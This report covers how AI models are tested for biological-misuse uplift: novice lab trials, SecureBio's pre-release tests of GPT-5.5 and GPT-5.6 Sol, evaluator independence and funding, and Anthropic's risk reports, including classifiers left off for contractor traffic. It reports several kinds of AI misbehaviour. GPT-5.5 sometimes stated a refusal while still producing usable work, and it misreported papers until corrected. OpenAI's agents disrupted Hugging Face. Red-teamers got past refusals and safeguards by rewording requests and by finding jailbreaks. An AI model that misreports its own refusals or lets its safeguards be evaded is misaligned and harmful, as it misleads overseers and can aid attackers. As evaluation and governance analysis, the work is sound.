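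The pooled estimate is useful because it draws on far more successes, but more than three-quarters of them came from measuring liquids and growing cells. It therefore provides less information about the harder tasks, where a would-be attacker is more likely to get stuck. The model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's summary presents that range, rounded, as its best estimate directly after the main percentages. A reader could easily mistake it for the planned result, whose range starts much lower.

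Another exploratory analysis divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A model that accounts for this ordering gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Hong and colleagues had also registered a halfway milestone for each task in advance. The AI group was ahead on three of the four and level on the fourth, but none of the differences was significant.

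These results suggest that AI helped novices get started and make some progress. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible for a determined person with more than eight weeks, but it depends on whether persistence can overcome the remaining obstacles.

### Large gains on computer-based tasks

The study by Scale AI and SecureBio found much more uplift with AI models from the same period. With AI, novices' overall accuracy more than tripled on computer-based biology problems, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people who answered written questions with and without AI, and 47 others who had technical backgrounds and could program. These 47 worked on longer problems involving code, and most completed one task, either with AI or without.

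Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The largest gap was on a coding task about designing DNA fragments, where novices with AI averaged 78% and those without it averaged 17%. On three of the four sets with scores from experts, the novices with AI outscored the experts, who had worked without it.

The exception was a long virology task on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped most. The result is hard to interpret because the participants' instructions had an omission and the models refused some requests, but the explanation is reasonable.

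This study also has weaknesses. All the results on written questions came from only ten people. Some participants found a few of the questions online, and the researchers relied partly on trust to keep the comparison group from using AI. These problems alone are unlikely to explain a gain of this size.

Part of the contrast with the laboratory trial also comes from how often people succeeded without AI. On a task where 5% of people succeed without help, AI could in principle multiply the success rate by 20. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect assistance could have multiplied the rate by only about 1.8. This limit does not explain the result for assembling DNA, where 82% of the internet group failed and AI had plenty of room to help.

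### Wrong advice and inexperienced hands

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn as apprentices, through repetition under someone more experienced. Her first example is moving liquid with a pipette, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before they succeed.

The trial only partly supports this view. Half of the internet group passed the liquid-measuring test within about three days, without a teacher. More than half also learned to grow cells, a skill people traditionally acquire from a mentor. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique matters. But YouTube was compared with several AI models individually, and the AI group spent more time with those models than with any single website.

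The result for DNA assembly is harder to explain by a lack of hands-on skill, because participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose suitable materials before they did anything by hand. Active Site had expected AI to help most on this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, but it was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got both the analysis and the choice of materials wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but submitted correct ones no sooner.

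SecureBio and RAND later examined this task in detail, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that 60 people in the AI group requested materials. The original paper had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

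This changes the estimate of how hard the physical work was. Under the new count, the success rate among people with the right materials rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). More than half of those who requested materials would have failed regardless of their manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is best read as an upper figure, because people who chose badly might also have been clumsier in the laboratory. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still did not succeed, so inexperience or lack of time stopped many of them. The numbers also cover only the AI group, so they show where its members went wrong but not whether people without AI went wrong at the same points less often.

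Limited skill in using AI probably contributed too. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. The true share may be lower, since the data did not include images sent to Claude. Heavier AI users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

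Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense on questions the models usually answer correctly. Deferring would have hurt people whose model had recommended the wrong materials. Even with AI, participants in that study were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

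The evidence therefore supports a combination of explanations, which have different implications for the future. If novices' lack of practical skill were the main obstacle, better models would change little. Developers can reduce wrong advice, however, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift, but their retest covered only the models' advice and did not measure what novices could do with it.

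### The limits of one trial

The trial's most obvious limit is the age of the models. A result from the summer of 2025 is little evidence about systems released at the end of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. They also note that biology-specific assistants and tools that automate laboratory work could make a model more useful than it was through the ordinary chat windows in the trial.

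Ho and Berg had warned that a laboratory trial could mislead in either direction, and both concerns apply to this one. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and Active Site had simplified some of the tasks. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks of half-days, study at night and ask other people for advice under a pretext. An attacker would probably also be more determined than people earning an hourly wage and a completion bonus.

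The trial also leaves out experts. Hong and colleagues point out that trained people can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a model that misleads a beginner. If so, AI could already be helping skilled attackers while trials with novices still find little effect. A company that waited for a clear result in novices before strengthening its safeguards could miss this risk.

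A trial with experts would be harder to run. In a post published by METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, explains that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success is hard to define when the task is to design something new. Such research would also need closer oversight, because its results could be dangerous. Experts differ more in ability than novices do, so it might help to have each person do similar tasks with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten participants.

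### Money, staff and release schedules

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are cheaper to rerun, but he says models now beat most of them within months. He considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since a team of four worked on the trial full-time for more than a year.

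The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. AI developers fund the forum, so companies with an interest in the result helped pay for the trial. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-person advisory board that authorised publication. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with design and operations. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders gave advice but had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Registration and blinding make it difficult for a sponsor to influence the main result, and the analysis code is public. These protections do less to prevent sponsors from influencing which questions researchers ask.

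Righetti's main argument is that a trial takes too long to run before every release. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. He instead proposes running trials about twice a year, as Ho and Berg had suggested, and using the results to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little expense. But if everyone can use every model, as in 2025, the result cannot be credited to any one model.

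This schedule works only if a company can reverse its decision. The developer of a closed model can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He accepts that the argument fails for irreversible releases, including open-weight models. Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the last session, while SecureBio estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. If a trial of closed models found a large effect, an equally capable open model might already be available to download by the time the results were published.

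Righetti wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good classifiers take months to develop. Anthropic had already done so with Claude Opus 4, and a trial with only nine completions does not make that precaution a mistake. Righetti also suggests that companies think in advance about which trial results would require reliable safeguards.

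## SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 before release

A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes too long to run before every release, so outsiders testing a model at that stage rely on benchmarks and on conversations with it. SecureBio used both to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio and OpenAI each published an account of the test, so readers can compare SecureBio's findings with what OpenAI reported and see how much of the test depended on OpenAI's agreement.

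### Eight days of access

From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, or saved versions, of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that block hazardous biology requests, but the model could still refuse them because of its training. SecureBio ran its scored tests on the later checkpoint, starting with four sets of written questions.

| Question set | Subject | GPT-5.5's score | Share refused | Models that did better on the questions they answered |
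|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical work with viruses | 52.0% | 0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | 0% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (each refused about 16%) |

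GPT-5.5 outscored every human specialist on all four sets, except one person who answered only two questions on World Class Bio. SecureBio often gave experts only part of a test, so some individual comparisons are based on few questions.

The ranking among models depends on how one treats refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the World Class Bio questions it answered. If its refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to

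0.84 × 57.2% ≈ 48%

which is below GPT-5.5's. The higher figure is the better measure of what GPT-5.4 knows, as long as the questions it refused were about as hard as the rest. For Claude Opus 4 on the pathogen test, less than a tenth of the questions remain, and a score on so few says little about the whole.

SecureBio reports margins of error of between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. They are this narrow because it put every question to the model at least ten times, and they seem to describe how much the score varies from run to run. A different set of questions could change the score much more. World Class Bio has 96 questions, and if each is simply right or wrong, the standard error from the choice of questions is about

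√(0.532 × 0.468 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. Small leads on that test therefore mean little.

### Refusals that contained answers

SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 tasks to carry out as an agent, with software tools. Three of the tasks cover designing DNA fragments, synthesis screening and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three and beat the median expert, but it set no records. The others are nine steps in a protein-design project that uses biological AI tools. GPT-5.5 refused most of these steps so often that SecureBio had few complete attempts to judge.

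The refusals themselves turned out to be informative. Suppose that a model refuses in a share *R* of its attempts and earns an average score *A* between 0 and 1. If a refusal never contains anything useful, it earns nothing, so

*A* ≤ 1 − *R*

If refused attempts earned no points, a model that refused in 80% of attempts could score at most 20%. On at least three of the nine steps, GPT-5.5 scored higher than its refusal rate would allow under that rule. On one of those steps, it stated a refusal in every attempt but still earned points.

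SecureBio found the explanation in the transcripts. The model would decline, suggest a safer task and start work on that instead, and the result sometimes met the original task's requirements. Similarly, GPT-5.5 refused the synthesis screening task wholly or partly in 23% of attempts, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

A count of refusals would therefore overstate how safe the model was. The capability scores understate its safety, because SecureBio's corrected figures for the protein-design steps leave out every attempt with a refusal, even those in which the model went on to do some of the work. No one would have found the problem from either number without reading the transcripts. A partly correct answer on a benchmark may still be of little practical use to an attacker, and SecureBio did not test whether anyone could use the model's answers.

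### Twenty-two hours of conversation

Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in total talking to the two checkpoints. They wanted to know how the model would respond to dangerous questions and what the limits of its knowledge were.

GPT-5.5 generally discussed concepts and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thinks this limits the help a novice would get, but an experienced person, who already knows how to do the work, might still benefit from advice on a project's direction or where it is likely to get stuck.

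In one exercise, a scientist described a set of samples and a research aim, and GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. That study was unpublished, so the model probably did not copy the plan from the literature. This is a single case, but a multiple-choice test could not have provided this kind of evidence. The model also misread some papers and defended its misreading until the scientist pointed out the error. A beginner might not have noticed the error, and similar bad advice held back some of the novices in Active Site's trial.

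Refusals limited this part of the work too. Two of the three scientists had difficulty finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own fields. They also noticed that the wording of a request could weaken a refusal. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user, and said it was uncertain about this. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

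### What OpenAI reported and what it changed

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. The card's section on SecureBio is mostly a fair summary. It gives the dates of access, the state of the filters, SecureBio's uncertainty about determined users, and SecureBio's closing warning about experts. But it leaves out the scores. It also omits SecureBio's findings that some refusals contained useful content and that the wording of a request could weaken refusals. These two findings are the least favourable to the model's safeguards, and readers know about them only because SecureBio published its own report.

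OpenAI's in-house results look less alarming than SecureBio's. On two tests of laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-5.5 scored below expert baselines of 54% and 80%, although GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power, narrowly beat the second with 81.67%. These results are compatible with SecureBio's because OpenAI compared the model with a consensus of experts, which is usually harder to beat than the individual specialists in SecureBio's comparison. Both organisations found that the model outperformed experts on virology, but OpenAI's 350 virology questions also came from SecureBio, so its result does not independently confirm SecureBio's.

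The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, had better access than SecureBio. OpenAI gave CAISI a near-final version of the model and another that refused less often, which might have solved SecureBio's main difficulty. CAISI examined whether the models could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in capability over a version of GPT-5 trained without refusals.

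OpenAI does not say that SecureBio's test led to any change before release. It had already rated GPT-5.4 as "High" in biology and gave GPT-5.5 the same rating, so only evidence that the model had reached the top level, "Critical", would have changed the rating. Separately, expert red-teamers got past the model's own refusals on biological misuse. OpenAI used their findings to check its other safeguards, and reports that the final configuration blocked every serious case OpenAI had verified.

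The same card describes another outside test that had a visible effect. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find an attack that defeated the cybersecurity safeguards on all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated those safeguards several times, although a configuration error prevented the institute from checking the final version. SecureBio's work may have led to similar changes privately, but neither OpenAI's nor SecureBio's account shows any.

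Developers may arrange outside tests for reasons other than changing a decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes the purposes of such tests as confirming a company's safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the company's expertise. SecureBio's assessment served at least the last two purposes.

### A model without refusals: GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio received more access for its next published assessment, which covered GPT-5.6 Sol. Before OpenAI released the model to a limited group on 26 June 2026, SecureBio tested both the likely launch version and a "railfree" variant, which had no filters or trained refusals.

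On the synthesis screening task, the launch version refused outright, but the railfree variant scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested. With the access it had in April, SecureBio would have recorded a refusal and learned almost nothing about the model's underlying ability. SecureBio added that the approach the model found was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use.

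GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 68% on World Class Bio, which SecureBio describes as about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, but its April checkpoint scored 53.2%. SecureBio had planned to retest GPT-5.5 after its release, and a slightly different model or different settings could explain the six-point gap. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with the April checkpoint would show an improvement of about 15 points instead of nine.

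NTI (2026) has set up a working group on this kind of problem. According to its project description, a test result applies only to the specified system and procedure, and the system includes the prompts, tools, settings and safeguards as well as the model. By that definition, SecureBio's two figures for GPT-5.5 are separate results.

On another set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, recovering on average 82% of the originals' performance. SecureBio's scientists judged that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use work, though it still needed human judgement. They had no comparison group working without the model, so their conclusion about uplift is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

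After the limited release, SecureBio ran its BioTIER refusal test. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. When OpenAI released updated versions in August, it reported using the same set of safeguards as before. It may have adjusted them without saying so, but it announced no new protection in response to the result.

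### Rules for independent testing

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, has tried to standardise the terms of independent testing. Staff from SecureBio, RAND and METR spoke at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. In December 2025 the forum issued a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio helped write it.

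SecureBio later published its own principles, which explain how it applies AEF-1 and add further rules. The table compares the main principles with the company's role.

| Subject | SecureBio's rule | The company's part |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Request a near-final model, and one without filters or safety training | Decides what to provide, and for how long |
| Methods and analysis | Keep control of both | May offer suggestions |
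| Write-up | Publish its own report where disclosure is appropriate | Reads it first and identifies confidential business information |
| Redaction | Withhold infohazards and protected intellectual property, but never a result because it is unfavourable | Can dispute what is confidential |
| Held-back questions | Keep some questions private | Must not train on any of SecureBio's questions |
| Payment | Accept money for some tests, never on condition of a particular result, and disclose it | Pays in some cases |

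Access depends most on the company's consent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier research on audits, reports that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. SecureBio can decline a test and promises to tell readers when its access was inadequate, but without a legal right of access it cannot make a company hand over a model.

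Held-back questions depend much less on consent. SecureBio regularly compares a model's scores on questions the company has seen with its scores on similar questions kept private. If the company trained the model on the questions it had seen, the model should score better on those. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text into its tests to find leaked copies, keeps the answers to its private tests from the companies, and reports only overall scores, which makes it harder for a developer to target particular questions. The protection is incomplete because a company that hosts the model can in principle record every question it receives, including the private ones.

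SecureBio controls the analysis in its write-up, but the company sees the report before publication and can ask for confidential material to be removed. This works well when the confidential material has nothing to do with risk. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings said that confidential material can also be relevant to risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

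As a safeguard, an evaluator can say whether the redactions matter. SecureBio promises to do this, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check the claim, but an evaluator that made it falsely would risk its reputation.

### More access, more conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with privileges similar to an employee's. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what these evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved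 the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators could reveal whether it had made major redactions.

An earlier incident shows why the wording of such terms matters. After OpenAI's agents disrupted the AI platform Hugging Face in July, outside researchers investigated. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of the Reuters story, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the researchers' report and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. Under SecureBio's rules, a company could have asked for confidential information to be removed but would have had no say over tone or emphasis.

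In November OpenAI named four organisations to assess its internal models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None specialises in biology. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve team members and choose which employees they spoke to. Apollo would have four months inside the company, but OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of security, feasibility or intellectual property. The magazine disclosed a conflict of interest, since its parent company is suing OpenAI.

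Some conditions are reasonable, because an evaluator working inside a company sees far more commercially sensitive information than SecureBio saw through a remote interface. But conditions meant to protect secrets could also give the company control over the evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that excessive control over an assessor's notes and records could damage the assessment's credibility. They also suggest rotating evaluators so that nobody becomes too familiar with the company over repeated engagements. That would be difficult in biology, since few organisations have both the specialists and the private tests.

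### Who pays SecureBio

Mueller and Donoughe describe four kinds of funding in their review of 2025:

- a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving
- several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, including for research on AI agents and operational security
- licences for its evaluations, taken by several leading AI companies
- government work, through a research contract with CAISI and a share in a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

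They give no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much SecureBio would lose if the companies stopped paying.

SecureBio sometimes asks the AI company to cover the costs of an individual assessment and sometimes takes no money. Its principles require every public report to state which. OpenAI's summary in the GPT-5.5 system card describes SecureBio as an independent evaluator but does not mention whether anyone paid for the test, so a reader of that document alone could not judge their financial relationship. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting, found that most of the evaluation reports it examined left out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the type of access they had.

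### The charge of capture by industry

An evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper on how governments should design independent testing, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare the present arrangement with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

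The comparison fits SecureBio only in part. Banks needed the rating to sell the security, but OpenAI can release a model whatever SecureBio concludes, so SecureBio has less to sell. Its published findings also do not look lenient. Although it needs OpenAI's cooperation, it reported that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes contained answers and that GPT-5.6 Sol refused too few dangerous prompts. But developers, like the banks, can choose who evaluates them. A developer that disliked these reports could invite someone else next time, and the public might never learn why.

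SecureBio has another conflict of interest because it has helped AI companies filter their training data. When it then assesses a model, it may be judging the effects of its own advice. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. SecureBio's mix of work would be hard to reconcile with such a rule. But few people know both virology and AI testing, so a strict separation could leave developers without the best advice on their safeguards.

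SecureBio's payment never depends on the result, and no AI developer may control its work. AEF-1 adds that anyone who holds shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. These rules do more to limit direct pressure than to counter an evaluator's general wish to remain welcome.

Money from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers fund, raises a milder version of the same problem. A grant from the forum gives no single company much influence over SecureBio, but the members share interests, such as in which tests become standard.

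Two proposals for pooled funding differ on this point. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay compulsory fees to a separate administrator, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would have a role in governing it. Under this plan, OpenAI would have helped pay for the April test but could not have picked SecureBio to do it.

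An evaluator can also refuse company money, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) does by taking no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives. Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, AVERI's Miles Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator then needs other funding, and the Tech Policy Press article describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the purpose.

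### The charge against one philanthropic network

Much of the philanthropic money in this field comes through Coefficient Giving. It supports SecureBio and recommended one of the gifts supporting RAND's biosecurity strategy. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it invited applications for grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on evaluating AI capabilities. The people who write the tests, the people who interpret them and the people who advise governments on the results may therefore share a funder.

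Critics of this arrangement worry that one view of AI, in which rare catastrophes matter most, comes to dominate policy because its supporters fund so many of the experts. This could happen without anyone altering a result, and it would make agreement among several organisations weaker evidence than it appears. Kalkar and colleagues do not name Coefficient Giving, but they warn of an ideological "monoculture" and cite research which found that evaluators and AI company staff share social circles and schools of thought. They also complain that recent American bills concentrate on catastrophic risk and neglect more common harms.

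This is nearly the opposite of the criticism about industry money. A company that wants to sell a model benefits from a low estimate of the danger, while a donor worried about catastrophe may prefer to support groups that find danger. Having both kinds of funder could offset some of the bias in SecureBio's conclusions, but it would not correct a shared assumption about which risks deserve attention. Turning down company money would make SecureBio more dependent on its donors.

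Defenders of the funder have replied that it also paid for research sceptical of biological risk from AI, and RAND states that its donors do not influence its findings. The test scores have stronger support, because OpenAI, xAI and Reflection AI have run SecureBio's questions on their own models and got broadly similar results. All three had a commercial reason to expose a test that exaggerated what models can do. Their results support the scores but not the claim that high scores mean high risk, where a funder's outlook could matter more. Kalkar and colleagues have interests too, since their organisations would benefit if governments required testing of AI in everyday use.

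Disclosure helps less with this charge than with the other. Readers who know that Coefficient Giving supports SecureBio still cannot tell what a group with different funding would have tested. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and call for more research on how to manage them.

A second team with different funding and methods would be a more direct check. For GPT-5.5, that team was CAISI, which found no broad increase in dangerous capability over an earlier OpenAI model. SecureBio's warning was about the help GPT-5.5 could give experts, whether or not earlier models could do the same, so both findings can be true. The two testers are not entirely separate, however, because CAISI is one of SecureBio's clients.

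## Outside reviews of Anthropic's biological risk findings

In 2026 outsiders began to review Anthropic's written case that the danger from its models was low. That case depends on safeguards and judgement as well as test scores, whereas SecureBio's tests for OpenAI measured what particular models would do and refuse. SecureBio and METR read confidential versions of Anthropic's reports, while other reviewers worked only from what it had published. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run for about 50,000 contractors over most of a year. Its February report did not include this lapse because Anthropic had missed it.

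### The February case on known weapons

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 treats known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, the threat is an individual or small group with modest resources. Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It thinks chemical weapons are less likely to do comparable damage, because an attacker would need many smaller attacks and someone might notice the early ones. It sets aside nuclear and radiological weapons, which depend more on scarce materials than on knowledge.

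Anthropic wrote that its better-protected models might already meet the threshold it now calls CB-1, and it did not argue that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was too weak to help a novice. It said it was very unsure, because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and its tests used safe substitutes for the real tasks.

Some of the evidence was also old, since the report's planning trial and novice-level red-teaming had used Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Anthropic did not repeat them for Opus 4.6 because it reserves such expensive tests for weaker models that might not need strong safeguards. That is a sensible way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it left the company with automated scores and little direct evidence of how much more a novice could do with the newer model.

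The conclusion therefore depended almost entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were looking for them. It also hired firms to search hidden parts of the web for jailbreaks on sale. It had earlier estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. By February it knew of no such jailbreak since May 2025, although it had been slower than it hoped to fix those that testers reported privately.

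Anthropic grants vetted users exemptions from its classifiers. One large life-sciences company had up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Government users with security clearances had a separate version. Anthropic had also given less priority to reviewing conversations afterward because it had not found the results useful enough. It rated the overall risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

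### The February case on novel weapons

For novel weapons, Anthropic considered the risk that moderately resourced teams with expert support could cause far more damage than COVID-19. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help such teams, though the report's evidence was mixed.

| Test | Result for Opus 4.6 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions, from SecureBio | 0.603 | People with doctorates: 0.14 |
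| Six computational biology tasks, from the company Faculty | Above the upper threshold on three | Above the lower threshold on all six |
| Bioinformatics tasks | 0.732 (Opus 4.5) | Human experts: 0.623 |
| BioMysteryBench | 0.615 | Humans: 0.573 |
| Virology planning trial with experts, designed by Deloitte | 5.6 critical failures on average | 1.8 or more rules out the risk |
| Creative biology trial with experts | No example worried every expert | Some examples worried some experts |
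| Expert red-teaming | Sped up and broadened research | Not consistently original |

The models outscored people on the automated tests that had human scores. The claim that Opus 4.6 remained below the threshold rests on the last three rows, where experts judged the work. The planning trial is the strongest evidence of these, since the plans had about three times as many critical failures as Anthropic required to rule out the risk. The red-teamers also found invented citations, overconfidence and poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing.

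Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail what kind of AI help would matter most for a novel weapon, so it could not say how any of these scores related to the danger. It also had not extended its classifiers to cover this threat fully, because broader blocking might obstruct valuable medical research. It rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic thought the model could help with known weapons and not with novel ones, but it gave known weapons a better rating because it had safeguards to rely on for them.

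### Reviews of the unredacted text

By late July 2026, Andrew Liu of SecureBio had published the results of an external review of the report's chemical and biological section, based on the unredacted text. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a digest of biosecurity news, carries SecureBio's description of the review as "the first of its kind". That is fair for biology, but METR had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report on a different subject. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might undermine the organisations that use it, and commented on both the argument and the redactions.

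Access to the full text matters because Anthropic withheld parts of its case on known weapons. The public version lacks a section on safeguards and one of the eight ways Anthropic thought an attacker might get help. It also omits details of how the company vets exempt users and how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. Publishing some of this could help an attacker. But public readers judging whether "very low" is justified have to assume that the missing material wouldn't change the answer, while a reviewer with the full text can check.

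SecureBio had advised Anthropic on the threat model for known weapons, and Anthropic cited SecureBio's tests for both threats. SecureBio therefore knew the weaknesses of that evidence better than most outsiders, but it was also reviewing an argument it had helped shape. A second reviewer who had not worked on the threat model would have been useful.

METR's review of a different section of the February report shows how critical a reviewer with confidential access can be. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low. It had asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none thought so. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and pointed out that AI could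 speed up research to a dangerous degree well before fully automating it.

METR found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It still accepted the "very low" rating because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and prepared an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to reflect those changes.

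### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. Most news coverage focused on the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes, whose rating Anthropic had raised from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

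AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use those judgements in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the stronger biological safeguards, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms used for this work. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

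A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached Anthropic's review systems. The contractors worked for outside vendors, which did their own vetting. Anthropic wrote that many vendors' checks could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired by one of these vendors.

Anthropic had expected public jailbreaks on no more than one day in five, but here the classifiers were off every day for eleven months. About five times as many people had unfiltered access by accident as could have had it through the exemptions for companies and researchers. The contractors' models could still refuse harmful requests because of their training, but Anthropic had added classifiers because publicly known jailbreaks can overcome refusals in most models.

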